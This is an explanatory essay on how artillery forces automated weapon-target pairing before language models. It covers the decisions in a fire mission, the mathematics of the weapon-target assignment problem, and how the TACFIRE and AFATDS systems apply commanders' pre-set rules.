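# Automatic weapon-target pairing before language models: AFATDS, GIS Arta and Delta

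## The decisions inside an artillery fire mission

Weapon-target pairing means choosing which available weapon and ammunition to use against which target. Artillery units at war make this choice constantly, even though gun crews usually cannot see their targets, several units want the same guns at once, and ammunition runs short. Armies have used software for part of this work for decades. The US Army and Marine Corps use the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS). Ukrainian gunners began using a program called GIS Arta in the years after 2014, and Ukrainian forces now also share a digital battlefield map called Delta.

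Armies began automating these choices long before large language models, the text-generating systems behind much of the current argument about military AI. Several wars have therefore left a record of what officers did once software had made part of a choice for them. That record provides evidence about which decisions people kept, which they moved into rules written beforehand, and which they gave up.

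Pairing sits inside a longer process, the fire mission: one request to attack a target with indirect fire (fire at something the gun crew cannot see), from the first report to the rounds landing and someone assessing the result. Seven decisions go into it:

1. What the object is: an enemy infantry platoon, say, or a group of farm workers.
2. Whether it may be attacked, under the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's orders.
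3. How urgent it is, compared with the other targets waiting.
4. Which weapon takes it, with what ammunition and how much.
5. Whether the fire has clearance, meaning that it will not endanger friendly troops or aircraft or break a restriction on the map.
6. What the firing data are: the direction, elevation and other settings for the gun.
7. Who gives the order to fire.

Permission to attack and clearance are separate decisions. An enemy truck on an empty road may be a lawful target, but nobody can fire at it while a friendly helicopter is crossing the path of the shells. A working hospital may be off limits even when no friendly soldiers or aircraft are near it.

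### One mission, worked by hand

The U.S. Army's *FM 6-30*, a manual for artillery observers, divides the work among an observer, a fire direction centre and the guns, which the Army calls the eyes, brain and brawn. Suppose an observer travelling with an infantry platoon sees about thirty men crossing open ground and concludes that they are enemy infantry. He must also report their location. With a map, compass and binoculars, he will misplace a target by about 500 metres on average, which the Army says was no better than in the Second World War.

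The observer's team must also pick a legal target. The Army's example of a bad choice is a battalion of 155 mm howitzers firing shells full of bomblets at a sniper in a heavily populated town, which wastes firepower and may break the rule of proportionality.

He then radios a call for fire in three short transmissions, and the fire direction centre reads each one back. The call gives his identity, the type of mission, the target's location and description, how he would like the guns to engage it, and how he wants to control the fire. It is "a request for fire, not an order", unless he already has authority to order fire. He may ask for a particular shell or for a whole battalion's guns, but only a higher headquarters may specify which unit fires. On an insecure radio the centre also challenges him for a code, and treats a reply that takes more than 20 seconds as suspect. These checks establish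 that the centre heard correctly and that the caller is genuine, but not that the thirty men are enemy infantry. Nobody at the centre can see the men, so every later decision rests on the observer's description.

At the centre, the fire direction officer decides whether to engage, with which unit and how much ammunition. This is called tactical fire direction. He might, for example, assign the platoon to one battery at four rounds per gun. *Delivery of Fires*, a chapter of an Army manual from the years of TACFIRE, an early artillery command computer, defines the fire order as the officer's decision on "whether and how" to attack. He can attack at once, wait until a current mission ends, pass the request to another centre or cancel it. His decision depends on his level of command. A battalion officer considering a brigade's mission may see a single automatic weapon as trivial, while the officer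 of a battery supporting the company under fire from it may see it as critical.

To pair the target with a weapon, the officer asks which units are in range and ready, what shells they hold, and what effect the commander wants. Suppression keeps the enemy from operating while the fire lasts. Neutralisation knocks a unit out temporarily, and destruction normally does so permanently. The Army equates neutralisation with casualties of 10 percent or more and destruction with 30 percent. The officer looks for the combination of unit and shell that achieves the effect with the least ammunition. Lighter guns respond faster than heavy ones, and a surprise volley needs a battery whose position survey and weather data are current. Surprise matters a great deal because men under fire lie down. Army planners assume that half of an attacking force is standing when the first volley lands and that nobody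 is standing for the second.

This work was always approximate. The Army's full tables of weapon effects took too long to consult for a target that had just appeared, so *Delivery of Fires* recommends a quick-reference scale of average values. Even the full tables came with a caution that about half the rounds would do less damage than the listed figure. Comparisons between a computer's pairing and a human's should account for how often the human relied on experience or an average read off a scale.

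The centre then tells the observer its decision, which may differ from his request. In one example from the observer's manual, he requests bomblet shells and the fire direction officer substitutes shells with a proximity fuze, which burst above the ground. The choice of weapon does not always begin at the centre. The officer who supervises a company's observers can let a well-trained one call any available weapon directly, assign another to a single firing unit, and make a third send every request through company headquarters. The U.S. Army describes the direct route as the most responsive and the route through headquarters as giving the most control, and commanders made that trade-off for each observer without a computer.

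The U.S. Army's *Fire Support* (2011), since superseded, assigns clearance of fires to yet another person, the commander of the ground troops the guns are supporting. If the shells would land in a neighbouring unit's area, the commander must first get that unit's agreement. The airspace must also be clear.

Technical fire direction, normally the job of the battery's own fire direction centre, means computing the settings a weapon needs to hit a given point, such as direction and elevation, from inputs such as map position, wind, shell weight and propellant temperature. The U.S. Army and U.S. Marine Corps' *FM 6-40/MCWP 3-1.6.19* sets out the steps for doing this by hand. It is the natural place to start automating because it depends less on judgement than the other decisions do. If two crews get very different elevations from the same inputs and method, at least one of them is wrong, whereas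 two officers can disagree about how urgent a target is without either having made a mistake.

Finally, the fire direction officer commits the guns, and the centre sends them fire commands. The crews normally fire when ready. If the observer, who is the only person watching the target, has said "at my command", they load, report ready and wait for him to say "fire". He can also stop the firing at once by calling "check firing".

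### What commanders settle before a target appears

Even in a hand-worked mission, people do not make all seven decisions afresh. Staffs write much of the answer down beforehand.

The high-payoff target list is the commander's ranked list of the kinds of target whose loss would most help the plan. A division about to cross a river might rank enemy rocket launchers first, air defence radars second and ammunition trucks third. *Target Value Analysis*, an appendix to an Army fire support manual, explains how a division's staff builds the list. They start with the targets that matter most to the enemy commander and rank them by relative worth. Then they remove targets that are out of the division's range, too large or too hard for its weapons, or that its sensors cannot find regularly and in time. The final list includes only targets the division can find and hit, so it may omit a very valuable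 one. The staff refers some of the omitted targets to higher headquarters or to aircraft.

Target selection standards set how good a report must be before units attack the target. A staff might, for example, refuse to fire at a mortar unless the reported position is accurate to within 100 metres and less than ten minutes old. *Targeting, Target Acquisition, and the Military Decision Making Process*, a chapter of Army doctrine on finding targets, treats a report that falls short as only an indicator, which units do not attack. The standards cover location accuracy, time and whether the target is moving. Because they mostly test location and timing, a precise, recent report of a wrongly identified object can pass.

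The attack guidance matrix, which the commander approves, sets out which targets to attack, how, when and with what effect. One row might read: enemy artillery, neutralise, as soon as acquired. *Target Value Analysis* allows three entries for timing (immediate, as acquired, or planned for later) and advises staffs to limit "immediate" to two categories of target, because marking every target "immediate" would give none of them priority. The commander can also use the matrix to withhold fire. For example, a commander may leave enemy command posts alone because intercepts of their radio traffic are proving useful, which an observer could not tell from looking at a command post.

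Fire support coordination measures are lines and areas on the map that permit, restrict or forbid fire. A no-fire area around a hidden scout team, for example, keeps shells and their effects away from it. The U.S. Army allows fire into a no-fire area only if the headquarters that set it up approves a particular mission, or if a unit attacked from inside the area returns fire with the minimum force needed to defend itself. A restrictive fire area bars only fire that exceeds stated limits. Other measures allow fire without further coordination. Artillery may fire at any time beyond a coordinated fire line, within the boundaries of the headquarters that set the line, and any weapon may fire into a free-fire area. Most of these measures concern clearance, but commanders also use them to protect civilians and religious or cultural sites, and in those cases the measures are also part of the decision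 about permission.

Engagement authority is the right, held by a named level of command, to decide that a particular target will be attacked. A manoeuvre commander exercises it when he authorises a radar crew to send high-payoff targets straight to a firing unit, bypassing the headquarters staff who would normally handle them. American units call one such arrangement a quickfire net. In a March 2025 briefing, NTC's Wolf Team (2025), the fire support trainers at the Army's National Training Center, described nets on which a radar or a cavalry unit reports directly to a battery, and clearance is requested only where map measures have not already given it. The trainers repeatedly found that brigades kept control centralised instead, and attributed this to a lack of training, detailed permissive planning and trust.

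All these devices replace a judgment about one target with a rule about a class of targets. This is faster, and it applies a commander's priorities in places where the commander is not present. But a rule can stay in force after the reasons for it have gone. *Delivery of Fires* warns that if ammunition fails to arrive or new enemy units appear, earlier guidance can become "inadequate or even dangerously wrong". It adds that officers working by hand need to revise their guidance just as much, but are much less likely to overlook the need. Someone who applies a rule personally in each mission has a chance to notice that it no longer fits, and that chance is lost when software applies the rule.

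### Four degrees of automation

Software can take part in any of the seven decisions, to four degrees.

At the lowest level of automation, the computer does the arithmetic after people have chosen the target and the unit. The U.S. Army's *FM 6-40-3* (1970) describes one such machine, the FADAC gun direction computer, as a fire direction centre's primary means of solving the gunnery problem.

Software that recommends proposes an answer to a question of judgment, which a person must then accept. TACFIRE could use stored effects data and the commander's criteria to select ammunition and firing units, and officers could override those criteria manually in urgent cases. The Army held that automation "does not change what we do but how we do it". Yet the chapter that defines a fire order as an officer's decision also describes the TACFIRE computer as "simply a device that produces a fire order".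 Both descriptions are true only if the officer actually considers the computer's output.

A third kind of software sends the mission on to the guns unless a person stops it, whereas a recommendation goes no further until someone accepts it. AFATDS lets a staff choose the points at which missions wait for a person. A fourth kind fires the weapon without a human order for that particular target, as some air defence systems can.

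Each degree describes what software does to one decision, so a single system can stand at different degrees for different decisions. TACFIRE left the decision to attack to an officer, but it set the order in which he reviewed requests. If a commander had given priority to one battalion's zone, TACFIRE moved any request to fire into that zone to the front of the queue for immediate review. The officer still decided every mission he reached. But the Army expected many more calls for fire than its guns could answer with the effect the commander wanted, so some requests would wait or go unfired, and the priority setting entered before the battle helped determine which ones.

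## Assignment theory and the first artillery computers, 1958 to 1990

In the late 1950s, artillery officers paired guns with targets by experience and rough averages, while a few American researchers were asking how to calculate the best pairing. Merrill Flood suggested a model at a Princeton conference in March 1957, according to *Flood's Assignment Model for Small Kill Levels*, a letter that a journal printed two years later. *A Target-Assignment Problem* (Manne, 1958) simplified the model so that the standard computing methods of the day could solve it. Researchers now call this the weapon-target assignment problem. It covers all the weapons and targets together, whereas a fire direction officer mostly takes requests as they come in.

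### The formula

The aim is to leave the enemy with as little of value as possible. In its usual form, the problem is to choose the assignments that minimise

Σⱼ Vⱼ Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

while keeping Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every weapon i. The symbols mean:

- i numbers the weapons, and j numbers the targets.
- Vⱼ is the value of target j, meaning how much its destruction is worth to the side that is firing.
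- pᵢⱼ is the probability that weapon i destroys target j, so 1 − pᵢⱼ is the probability that the target survives that weapon.
- xᵢⱼ is the decision. It is 1 if weapon i fires at target j and 0 if it does not. Any number to the power 0 is 1, so a weapon that does not fire at a target has no effect on that target's chances.
- Πᵢ means "multiply over all the weapons", which gives the probability that target j survives everything fired at it.
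- Σⱼ means "add over all the targets".

The total is the target value that the firing side should expect to survive. The condition on xᵢⱼ means that each weapon engages at most one target. In *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003) use a slightly broader version that groups identical weapons by type and lets several weapons of one type fire at the same target.

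An invented example with two weapons and two targets shows how the formula works. Target A is worth 10 and target B is worth 6, and any hit destroys the target. Weapon 1 hits A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.7. Weapon 2 hits A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.1. If both weapons fire, there are four possible plans:

| Plan | Expected value left at A | Expected value left at B | Total |
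|---|---|---|---|
| Both weapons to A | 10 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8 | 6 | 6.8 |
| Weapon 1 to A, weapon 2 to B | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 | 7.4 |
| Weapon 1 to B, weapon 2 to A | 10 × 0.4 = 4 | 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 | 5.8 |
| Both weapons to B | 10 | 6 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 1.62 | 11.62 |

The best plan assigns weapon 1 to target B because weapon 2 is nearly useless against B. This is true even though weapon 1 is the better weapon against A and A is the more valuable target.

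A simple greedy rule does not find the best plan. It makes one assignment at a time, always choosing the one that removes the most value at that moment. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) calls this rule maximum marginal return. It first assigns weapon 1 to A, which removes 8. Weapon 2 can then remove another 1.2 at A or 0.6 at B, so it also goes to A. The greedy plan leaves 6.8, which is 1 more than the best plan leaves.

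### The judgment inside the values

Suppose the staff values B at 4 instead of 6. The split plan now leaves 4 + (0.3 × 4) = 5.2, and sending both weapons to A leaves 0.8 + 4 = 4.8, so the greedy plan is now the best one. If V is the value of B, the two plans are equal when 4 + 0.3V = 0.8 + V, which gives a V of about 4.6. A staff officer's choice between 4 and 5 for B's value therefore decides whether the best plan fires at B, even though the weapons and targets are the same.

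The probabilities are estimates too, and an error in them can also change the plan. If weapon 1's real chance against B were below about 0.53, both weapons should go to A even with B valued at 6. Test firings and battle records can correct these estimates, but no test firing can show what B is worth, because that depends on what the commander is trying to do. A bridge-laying vehicle may matter a great deal to a division defending a river line and very little once the enemy is across. Someone has to assign the value, as Ukraine's government has done more recently by awarding its units points for confirmed hits on different kinds of target.

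The form of the calculation also involves judgments. It adds the targets' values together, which assumes that each target's value is independent of what happens to the others. But destroying one of two bridges over a river may achieve little while the other stands. The calculation also compares plans by their average results. The split plan leaves A a 40 percent chance of surviving, against 8 percent if both weapons fire at it. If A is a rocket launcher about to fire on the division's headquarters, the commander may well prefer to fire both weapons at it. His staff could get that plan by raising A's value above about 13, but they would have to know that the calculation needed correcting.

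The basic formula also gives no reason to hold fire. An extra shot never increases the surviving value, so a program that follows the formula will use every weapon that has any chance of a hit. *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues, 2026) points out that real defenders do not fire everything they have, and suggests adding the cost of each weapon to the total. Mammadov and colleagues add such a cost. A person must choose this number too, and it has to be on the same scale as the targets' values. The formula does not include permission or clearance, so somebody has to settle them first and remove any target or pairing that is off limits.

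### How hard it is to find the best plan

With two weapons and two targets, there are few enough plans to check by hand, but with 20 of each, and every weapon firing, there are 20 to the power 20, or about 100 million billion billion. Clever methods can avoid checking them all, but Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the yes-or-no version of the problem, whether any assignment leaves no more than a given value, is NP-complete. Checking a proposed plan takes only some multiplication and addition, but finding one that meets the limit can be far harder. No known method is certain to be fast on every large case, and such a method would also lead to fast solutions for thousands of other problems that have none so far.

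A small case shows why the problem is hard. Suppose there are two targets of equal value and four weapons numbered 2, 3, 4 and 6. Weapon 2 leaves either target a 1/2 chance of surviving, weapon 3 leaves it a 1/3 chance, and the others follow the same rule. If weapons 2 and 3 fire at one target and weapons 4 and 6 at the other, the targets' survival chances are 1/6 and 1/24. The best plan makes the products of the weapons' numbers equal, with 2 and 6 against one target and 3 and 4 against the other, so that each target has a 1/12 chance of surviving. A program that always found the best plan could therefore tell whether any list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal products, which is an NP-complete problem. *Weapon-target assignment problem* (2013) bases a proof on the closely related SUBSET PRODUCT, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers on a list multiply to a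 given number.

Researchers looked for easier cases from the start. *On Optimum Target Assignments* (denBroeder, Ellison and Emerling, 1959) gave an explicit solution for a model in which only the number of targets destroyed matters. If all the weapons are identical, the greedy rule gives the best plan, because there are no specialised weapons to waste on the wrong target.

Manne approached the general problem with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. He credited this approach to George Dantzig, a founder of linear programming. On a suitable scale, a weapon with a 50 percent chance of destroying a target counts as one unit of damage and a weapon with a 75 percent chance counts as two. Together they make three units, and the target's chance of surviving is one half cubed, or one eighth. The surviving value follows a smooth curve as the units add up. A few straight lines can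 approximate the curve, so linear programming, a standard method for problems made of straight lines, can solve the approximate problem. Manne found that the approximation would ordinarily be close.

Exact answers took much longer. Ahuja and colleagues wrote in 2003 that no existing exact method could solve even a problem with 20 weapons and 20 targets. Their own programs solved problems with up to 80 of each exactly and found nearly optimal plans for 200 of each within a few seconds. By December 2026, Pytlak and colleagues could solve an 80-by-80 problem in about 0.02 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer, and one with 10,000 of each in about three minutes.

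The fastest method in the tests Dimitris Bertsimas and Alex Paskov published in 2025 works with patterns. A pattern is a set of weapons aimed at one target. The program starts with a few patterns, finds the best combination that uses no weapon twice, and calculates how much each weapon contributes to it. It then searches for new patterns that remove more value than their weapons contribute in the current combination. In the two-target example, weapon 1 removes 4.2 at B. Adding it to weapon 2 against A would remove only a further 3.2, so that pattern is not worth using. When no worthwhile pattern is left, the best combination may still contain fractions, such as half of one pattern and half of another. The program removes these by dividing the problem into separate cases.

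These speeds do not contradict the 1986 proof, which concerns the worst cases. Some large problems still take much longer to solve than others of similar size. With 5,000 targets, Pytlak and colleagues needed 22 seconds for 5,000 weapons but nearly 20 minutes for 7,500.

Realistic restrictions can increase solving time more than problem size does. Shin, Lee and Choi (2019), in *Weapon-Target Assignment Problem with Interference Constraints using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, planned the defence of a small area with two missile launchers. When they added the condition that the defending missiles must not collide or home in on one another, the solving time for 12 incoming targets rose from 2.4 seconds to over 8 hours. The program found a usable plan within 15 minutes, and the remaining hours went to checking whether a better one existed.

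For that reason, much of the field relies on heuristics, methods that usually give a good plan quickly but do not guarantee the best one. *Algorithm Suite for SDI MidCourse Weapons Allocation* (1987), written for the American missile defence programme known as Star Wars, uses heuristics explicitly because the problem is NP-complete.

Newer heuristics also work when units cannot share all their information. In the method of Mammadov and colleagues, each unit has data only on its own weapons and the shared list of target values. It estimates how much each possible change to its own assignments would improve the plan, and sends these estimates to the other units. All the units then accept the best changes, with at most one affecting any target in each round, because each unit's estimate assumes that no other unit has just fired at the same target. In the two-target example, with one unit per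 weapon and no penalty for using ammunition, the first round sends weapon 1 to A and weapon 2 to B, leaving 7.4. The second round moves weapon 2 to A, leaving 6.8, and the third moves weapon 1 to B, leaving 5.8. This is the best plan, but in general the units stop when no single change helps, even if making two changes at once would give a better plan.

### Firing once, or firing and looking

The work described so far addresses the static version of the problem, in which the planner knows all the targets and assigns all the weapons at once. In the dynamic version, the defender fires some weapons, checks which targets survive, and then decides how to use the rest. This approach, which planners call shoot-look-shoot, saves the ammunition that a static plan would fire at targets already destroyed.

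Pytlak and colleagues measured the benefit in simulations. With 400 weapons and 400 targets, firing everything at once left an average surviving value of 2,458. Spreading the same weapons over three rounds and checking results after each reduced that to between about 1,270 and 1,330. Around 40 targets survived either way, but those left after three rounds were less valuable. With 200 weapons against 100 targets, the three-round defence left nothing. With only 20 weapons against 80 targets, checking made no clear difference, because targets always outnumbered the remaining weapons.

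The simulations assume that the defender always learns correctly which targets survived and that no new ones appear. An artillery observer looking at a smoke-covered hillside has neither advantage. In the field, the benefit of checking depends on how reliably someone can assess the damage and whether the surviving targets stay put in the meantime.

A complete dynamic plan is also far harder to calculate than a static one. It needs a best response for every combination of targets that might survive, and 30 targets have over a billion combinations. Pytlak and colleagues avoid this by planning all the remaining rounds, carrying out only the first, checking the results and planning again. These plans do not allow in advance for the different ways a round might turn out, and Pytlak and colleagues describe an effective method for doing so as an open problem.

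### FADAC and TACFIRE

The computers the US Army sent to its artillery units did not solve the assignment problem. The first, the FADAC gunnery computer of the 1960s, only calculated firing data. Accurate data could raise the probability of a hit in the formula, but officers still supplied the values and made the assignments.

TACFIRE, the Tactical Fire Direction System, automated part of the choice of which units would fire at a target. The Army began fielding it in the late 1970s and bought 32 division sets, according to the US Congress's audit office (GAO, 1986). *Command and Control of the American Fire Support System* (Brant, 1986) describes how it handled a mission. An observer or fire support officer sent a request, by voice or from a digital message device, to the artillery battalion's fire direction centre. The computer there drew up a fire order that assigned up to 15 units to the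 target, and it displayed a warning if the solution had a problem. The fire direction officer could recalculate the order, delete it or send it on. A smaller computer at the battery then calculated the gun settings, and a display at each howitzer showed them to the crew.

TACFIRE built the order from its stored effects data and the Commander's Criteria, messages in which the staff had set the volume of fire, the units to use, and the shell and fuze. For example, a staff might specify three volleys from two batteries, with proximity fuzes, against infantry in the open.

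Applying such rules differs from optimisation, although both produce a list of weapons and targets. Each rule is applied to one request at a time. It doesn't compare using a battery now with keeping it for another target, unless the staff foresaw the conflict and wrote a rule for it. The result can therefore depend on the order in which requests arrive. Suppose the rule in the two-target example is to give each target the best weapon still available. If the request about A arrives first, weapon 1 goes to A and weapon 2 to B, leaving 7.4. If the request about B arrives first, the same rule produces the best plan, leaving 5.8.

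TACFIRE's priority settings could move some requests up the queue, but the order of arrival evidently still mattered. *AFATDS* (Boutelle and Filak, 1996), an account of TACFIRE's replacement co-written by the Army's project manager, lists the end of "first in, first out" processing among the new system's advances.

Rules also let a staff avoid stating the target values that optimisation requires. A staff that allots six volleys to a tank company and two to a supply column has combined a judgment about their relative worth with one about how hard each is to destroy, without having to write down that one is worth 10 and the other 4. This makes the judgment harder to examine, but the rule is much easier to follow. An officer who reads "three volleys from two batteries" knows what the computer will propose. It is harder to predict from a table of values what an optimising program will do, because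 a small change to one target's value can move weapons away from another.

Optimisation was practical for some military planning in the same period. Klingman, Glover and Phillips (1989) reported a program for deploying and targeting the missiles of the US Strategic Air Command, which handled problems with 2,400 yes-or-no decisions and 984,000 other variables. Strategic planners could work from a target list drawn up long in advance, but a fire direction centre had to answer requests within minutes, using a machine based on 1960s technology, without knowing what the next request would be.

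Brant cites an Army study which found that TACFIRE did not carry out target value analysis effectively. GAO reports that the Army wanted the replacement to automatically select the most important targets and the "optimum method" for defeating them with the means available.

TACFIRE was also too big and heavy for most light divisions, which had no automated fire support system at all. Its computer could lock up at 75 °F (24 °C), so losing power to the air conditioner could soon disable it. Requests then crowded onto a voice radio channel with up to 15 users, where signal strength could override the staff's priorities. Brant writes that "the strongest radio gets the request", sometimes ahead of more important missions.

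### Who should control the guns

Brant, then an Army major at the staff college at Fort Leavenworth, was more concerned with who made the final decision than with the computer's calculations. He compared American, British and Soviet practice in the artillery battalions that directly supported front-line troops. He judged each army on whether it could concentrate its fire, respond quickly, survive attack, keep up with the troops and adapt to surprises.

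In the American system, the fire direction officer made the final decision from a computer shelter at the artillery battalion's headquarters. Another artilleryman, the fire support officer, worked beside the infantry or tank commander and knew how the battle was changing, but he could only request fire. Brant considered this the most important reason for TACFIRE's slow response. The fire direction officer might approve missions based on a situation that no longer existed. Requests also piled up during heavy fighting, and the order in which the computer queued them was difficult to override.

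The Army made this worse by keeping its experienced officers near the guns and usually giving a new lieutenant the job of company fire support officer. The post at brigade level called for a major, but a captain usually held it.

The British Army put its senior gunners forward. The commander of an artillery battalion normally travelled with the brigade commander he supported, and his battery commanders, who were majors, travelled with the battalion commanders. A captain served as forward observation officer with each company. He could call for fire from his own battery, and from more guns if his superiors had authorised it. Unlike an American observer's call, his was normally an order.

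The British were also about to introduce a computer system called the Battlefield Artillery Target Engagement System (BATES). It would rank the waiting missions by the commander's priorities and, once he had picked a target, recommend a fire order for him to approve. Brant expected it to make concentrated fire much faster, which the British wanted after the Falklands War of 1982, where the fire of single batteries had done little damage to dug-in Argentine troops. But he also expected control to shift towards the artillery battalion commander, who was further from the company that needed the guns and would usually mass his batteries on one target. A battery commander could then no longer guarantee fire to the troops he was accompanying.

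The Soviet army had automated only the technical calculations, with one computer in each artillery battalion. The battalion's commander sat beside the commander of the troops he was supporting, and the two reconnoitred the ground together before an attack. He then chose targets and fire within official norms, which set how much ammunition to fire, at what rate and with which units. These norms served much the same purpose as the Commander's Criteria in TACFIRE, but were applied without software.

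Brant thought this worked very well for a planned attack but badly for an unexpected one. A company commander who ran into trouble had to ask his battalion commander for artillery fire. The battalion commander passed the request to the artillery commander, who considered how it would affect the rest of the fire plan. Soviet gunners then checked the firing data at least three times. If the artillery battalion was supporting the troops without being attached to them, an unplanned request had "almost no chance of being fired".

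Brant concluded from this comparison that the fire support officer, who was beside the commander of the troops, should control the fire instead of the fire direction officer. He also wanted the Army to send its experienced officers forward and to require lieutenants to work in a battery before serving as a company's fire support officer. He expected automation to help by letting the officer at the front see the state of the guns and ammunition without being near them.

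He compared organisations and doctrine, and drew on reports from training exercises, but ran no trial of one arrangement against another. The Soviet case also complicates his conclusion. Soviet artillery commanders were both senior and well forward, yet a company in unexpected trouble still waited several minutes for fire, if it got any. Being close to the battle helped only an officer who was free to depart from the plan, as the British captain was with his own battery. The Army designed AFATDS to give the American fire support officer more of that freedom, by letting him enter his commander's priorities himself and direct the guns from the commander's side.

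## AFATDS and the rules a commander sets in advance, 1981 to 2002

AFATDS gave the fire support officer this freedom mainly through what the Army calls guidance settings. Before a battle, the staff beside the manoeuvre commander enter his priorities, limits and conditions, and the software applies them to every mission. These settings determine which request comes first, which weapon takes it and whether anyone looks at the mission before it reaches the guns.

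### Fifteen years of development

The Army listed TACFIRE's faults in a statement of need in March 1981. In May 1984 it hired the electronics company Magnavox to build and test a trial version of a replacement within 33 months. According to GAO's *Battlefield Automation* (1989), the work ran more than two years late, even though the Army had dropped 44 percent of the original software requirements in 1985. The trial software could handle 7 of 16 weapon systems and 5 of 54 types of fuze, a serious gap in a program meant to choose the best weapon and ammunition. Magnavox blamed a modem, a compiler and software written in a new programming language. The Army thought the company had also taken on more than it could deliver with the time and money available, and had temporarily lost about a fifth of its programmers.

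The Army still hoped to issue AFATDS in late 1992, which GAO considered optimistic. In March 1994 the Army ordered Magnavox to stop work on the second version because it was dissatisfied with progress on the first. Two months later, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Milestone Review Process for the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System* (1994) concluded that AFATDS was not ready for production. The first version could not communicate with some of its users' other systems, and it gave too little help with air strikes and naval gunfire.

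The Army tested Version 1 with the 1st Cavalry Division at Fort Hood, Texas, in August 1995. Boutelle and Filak report that it approved production that December. By September 1996 it was issuing the system to units, according to *Field Artillery* (1996), the artillery's professional bulletin. That was about four years later than planned.

Noble and Meisenzahl (1995), both members of the Army's AFATDS software team, wrote in *AFATDS—The FA's Doorway to the Digital Battlefield* that the August test had shown that Version 1 met the Army's operational requirements. Their statement is compatible with the Inspector General's criticism, which was partly that the requirements were incomplete. For example, the requirements did not specify whether or when AFATDS had to be able to locate a target from the readings of several sensors.

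Version 1 of AFATDS fully automated only three of the 27 functions that Noble and Meisenzahl list. Two produced orders to fire, and the third reported the status of missions. Version 1 left automated help with damage assessment to a later version. Separate computers continued to do the technical fire direction until a new version, due for release in April 2002, brought it into AFATDS.

### How a report becomes an order

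A fire mission starts when a report reaches an AFATDS terminal from an observer, a radar or an intelligence system. Older artillery computers set priorities partly by the type of message. *Reactive Targeting* (Moran and Swayne, 2001) explains that the interim system that followed TACFIRE put a call for fire ahead of an intelligence report, whatever targets they described. Radar crews therefore drew zones on the map around suspected enemy guns, so that a detection inside a zone went out as a call for fire. They had to keep adjusting the zones as the battle changed. AFATDS ignores the type of message and calculates priority from the information about the target.

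The software first filters the reports by checking each one against the commander's target selection standards, the targets already in the system, and the commander's list of excluded target types. The filters depend on accurate data. The Army's Firefinder radar, which traces enemy shells back to the guns that fired them, can merge all its detections within a radius of 238 metres into one average position. Moran and Swayne warn that this can place a target more than 200 metres from the actual gun.

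AFATDS then gives each mission a value from 0 to 100. Four factors go into it:

- the type of target;
- whether the target is on a list of on-call targets, which the staff planned earlier so that units could ask for fire on them;
- whether the request comes from a unit that the commander has given priority;
- whether the target is in a targeted area of interest, a place the staff have marked on the map as important.

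The staff give each factor a weight, and the mission value is the weighted average. One of the Army's sample screens gives 70 percent to target type, 20 percent to the requesting unit's priority, 10 percent to the marked areas and nothing to on-call targets. An invented example shows how much the mission value depends on these weights. A unit without priority reports a rocket launcher outside any marked area, and the unit with the highest priority reports a supply truck inside the most important one.

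| | Rocket launcher | Supply truck |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the target type | 100 | 40 |
| Value of the requesting unit's priority | 0 | 100 |
| Value of the area | 0 | 100 |
| Mission value with weights of 70, 20 and 10 percent | 70 | 58 |
| Mission value with weights of 40, 40 and 20 percent | 40 | 76 |

The sample weights put the launcher first, which a commander worried about enemy rockets might prefer. The other set puts the truck first, and a commander might prefer that when the leading battalion is in the middle of an attack. Staffs can also rank the four factors instead of weighting them. If they rank the requesting unit's priority first, AFATDS processes the highest-priority unit's missions before any others.

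The value of each target type comes from the high-payoff target list, which the staff enter along with the effect the commander wants. In a table the 4th Infantry Division drew up in 2001, the values of ten kinds of artillery target are spaced one point apart, from 100 for a 273 mm rocket launcher to 91 for a radar that locates guns. A single point puts one mission ahead of another when the two are otherwise equal, though no staff can judge a target's worth that finely.

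The commander can also overrule the calculation for a whole class of targets by giving it "immediate" precedence. AFATDS puts immediate targets ahead of those marked "as acquired", whatever their values. If the staff had marked rocket launchers "immediate" and trucks "as acquired", the launcher, with a value of 40, would come before the truck, with a value of 76. Only a few special targets go ahead of the immediate ones, such as final protective fires, the barrages planned to stop an enemy about to overrun a position.

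This ranking replaced first-in, first-out processing, so a valuable target goes to the front of the queue even if it arrives last. A less valuable one can wait a long time if better targets keep arriving. It may also drop out of the queue, because staffs can set a time limit for each type of target to stop the guns from firing at places that a mobile target has probably left.

### Checking the map and choosing the weapon

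AFATDS compares each target with the fire support coordination measures on its map. It adds a margin around the aim point, called a buffer distance, to allow for the effects of the shells. If an observer asks for fire in his own unit's zone, the software assumes he has cleared it. Fire into another unit's zone, across a restrictive measure or short of a permissive line produces a warning and an automatic request to the headquarters that set the measure. The mission then waits until every affected headquarters has cleared it.

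In 2002 this check did not cover the symbols that marked friendly units on the same map. A friendly platoon could appear right beside the target without triggering a clearance request, unless it was inside a zone or measure that triggered one. The Army intended to add a check on friendly units once its live reports of their positions had improved. In *Field Artillery*, Raymond Odierno and Thomas Swingle, two officers of the 1st Cavalry Division, had already warned staffs against clearing fire from the map display alone. AFATDS could show only the positions it had received, and those of units without AFATDS were often older, so staffs still had to check with the manoeuvre commanders.

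The size of the buffer is a judgment about risk. An Army guide recommended 300 metres for cannon and rockets and 500 metres for air attack. In an exercise set in a populated urban area, the 4th Infantry Division's artillery commander chose 600 metres for cannon and 2,000 metres for rocket launchers, which left his staff with many more clearance requests to handle. Civilian casualties in the exercise stayed low and the brigade commanders still thought the artillery responsive, but nobody repeated the exercise with smaller buffers for comparison.

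To choose a weapon, AFATDS first excludes any kind whose cut-off, or minimum mission value, is higher than the value of the mission. Staffs generally set low cut-offs for mortars and cannon and high ones for missiles and aircraft, so that the software does not propose a scarce missile for a supply truck. AFATDS then compares the remaining weapons by their condition, the ammunition they hold, the effect of that ammunition on the target, and any limits the commander has set.

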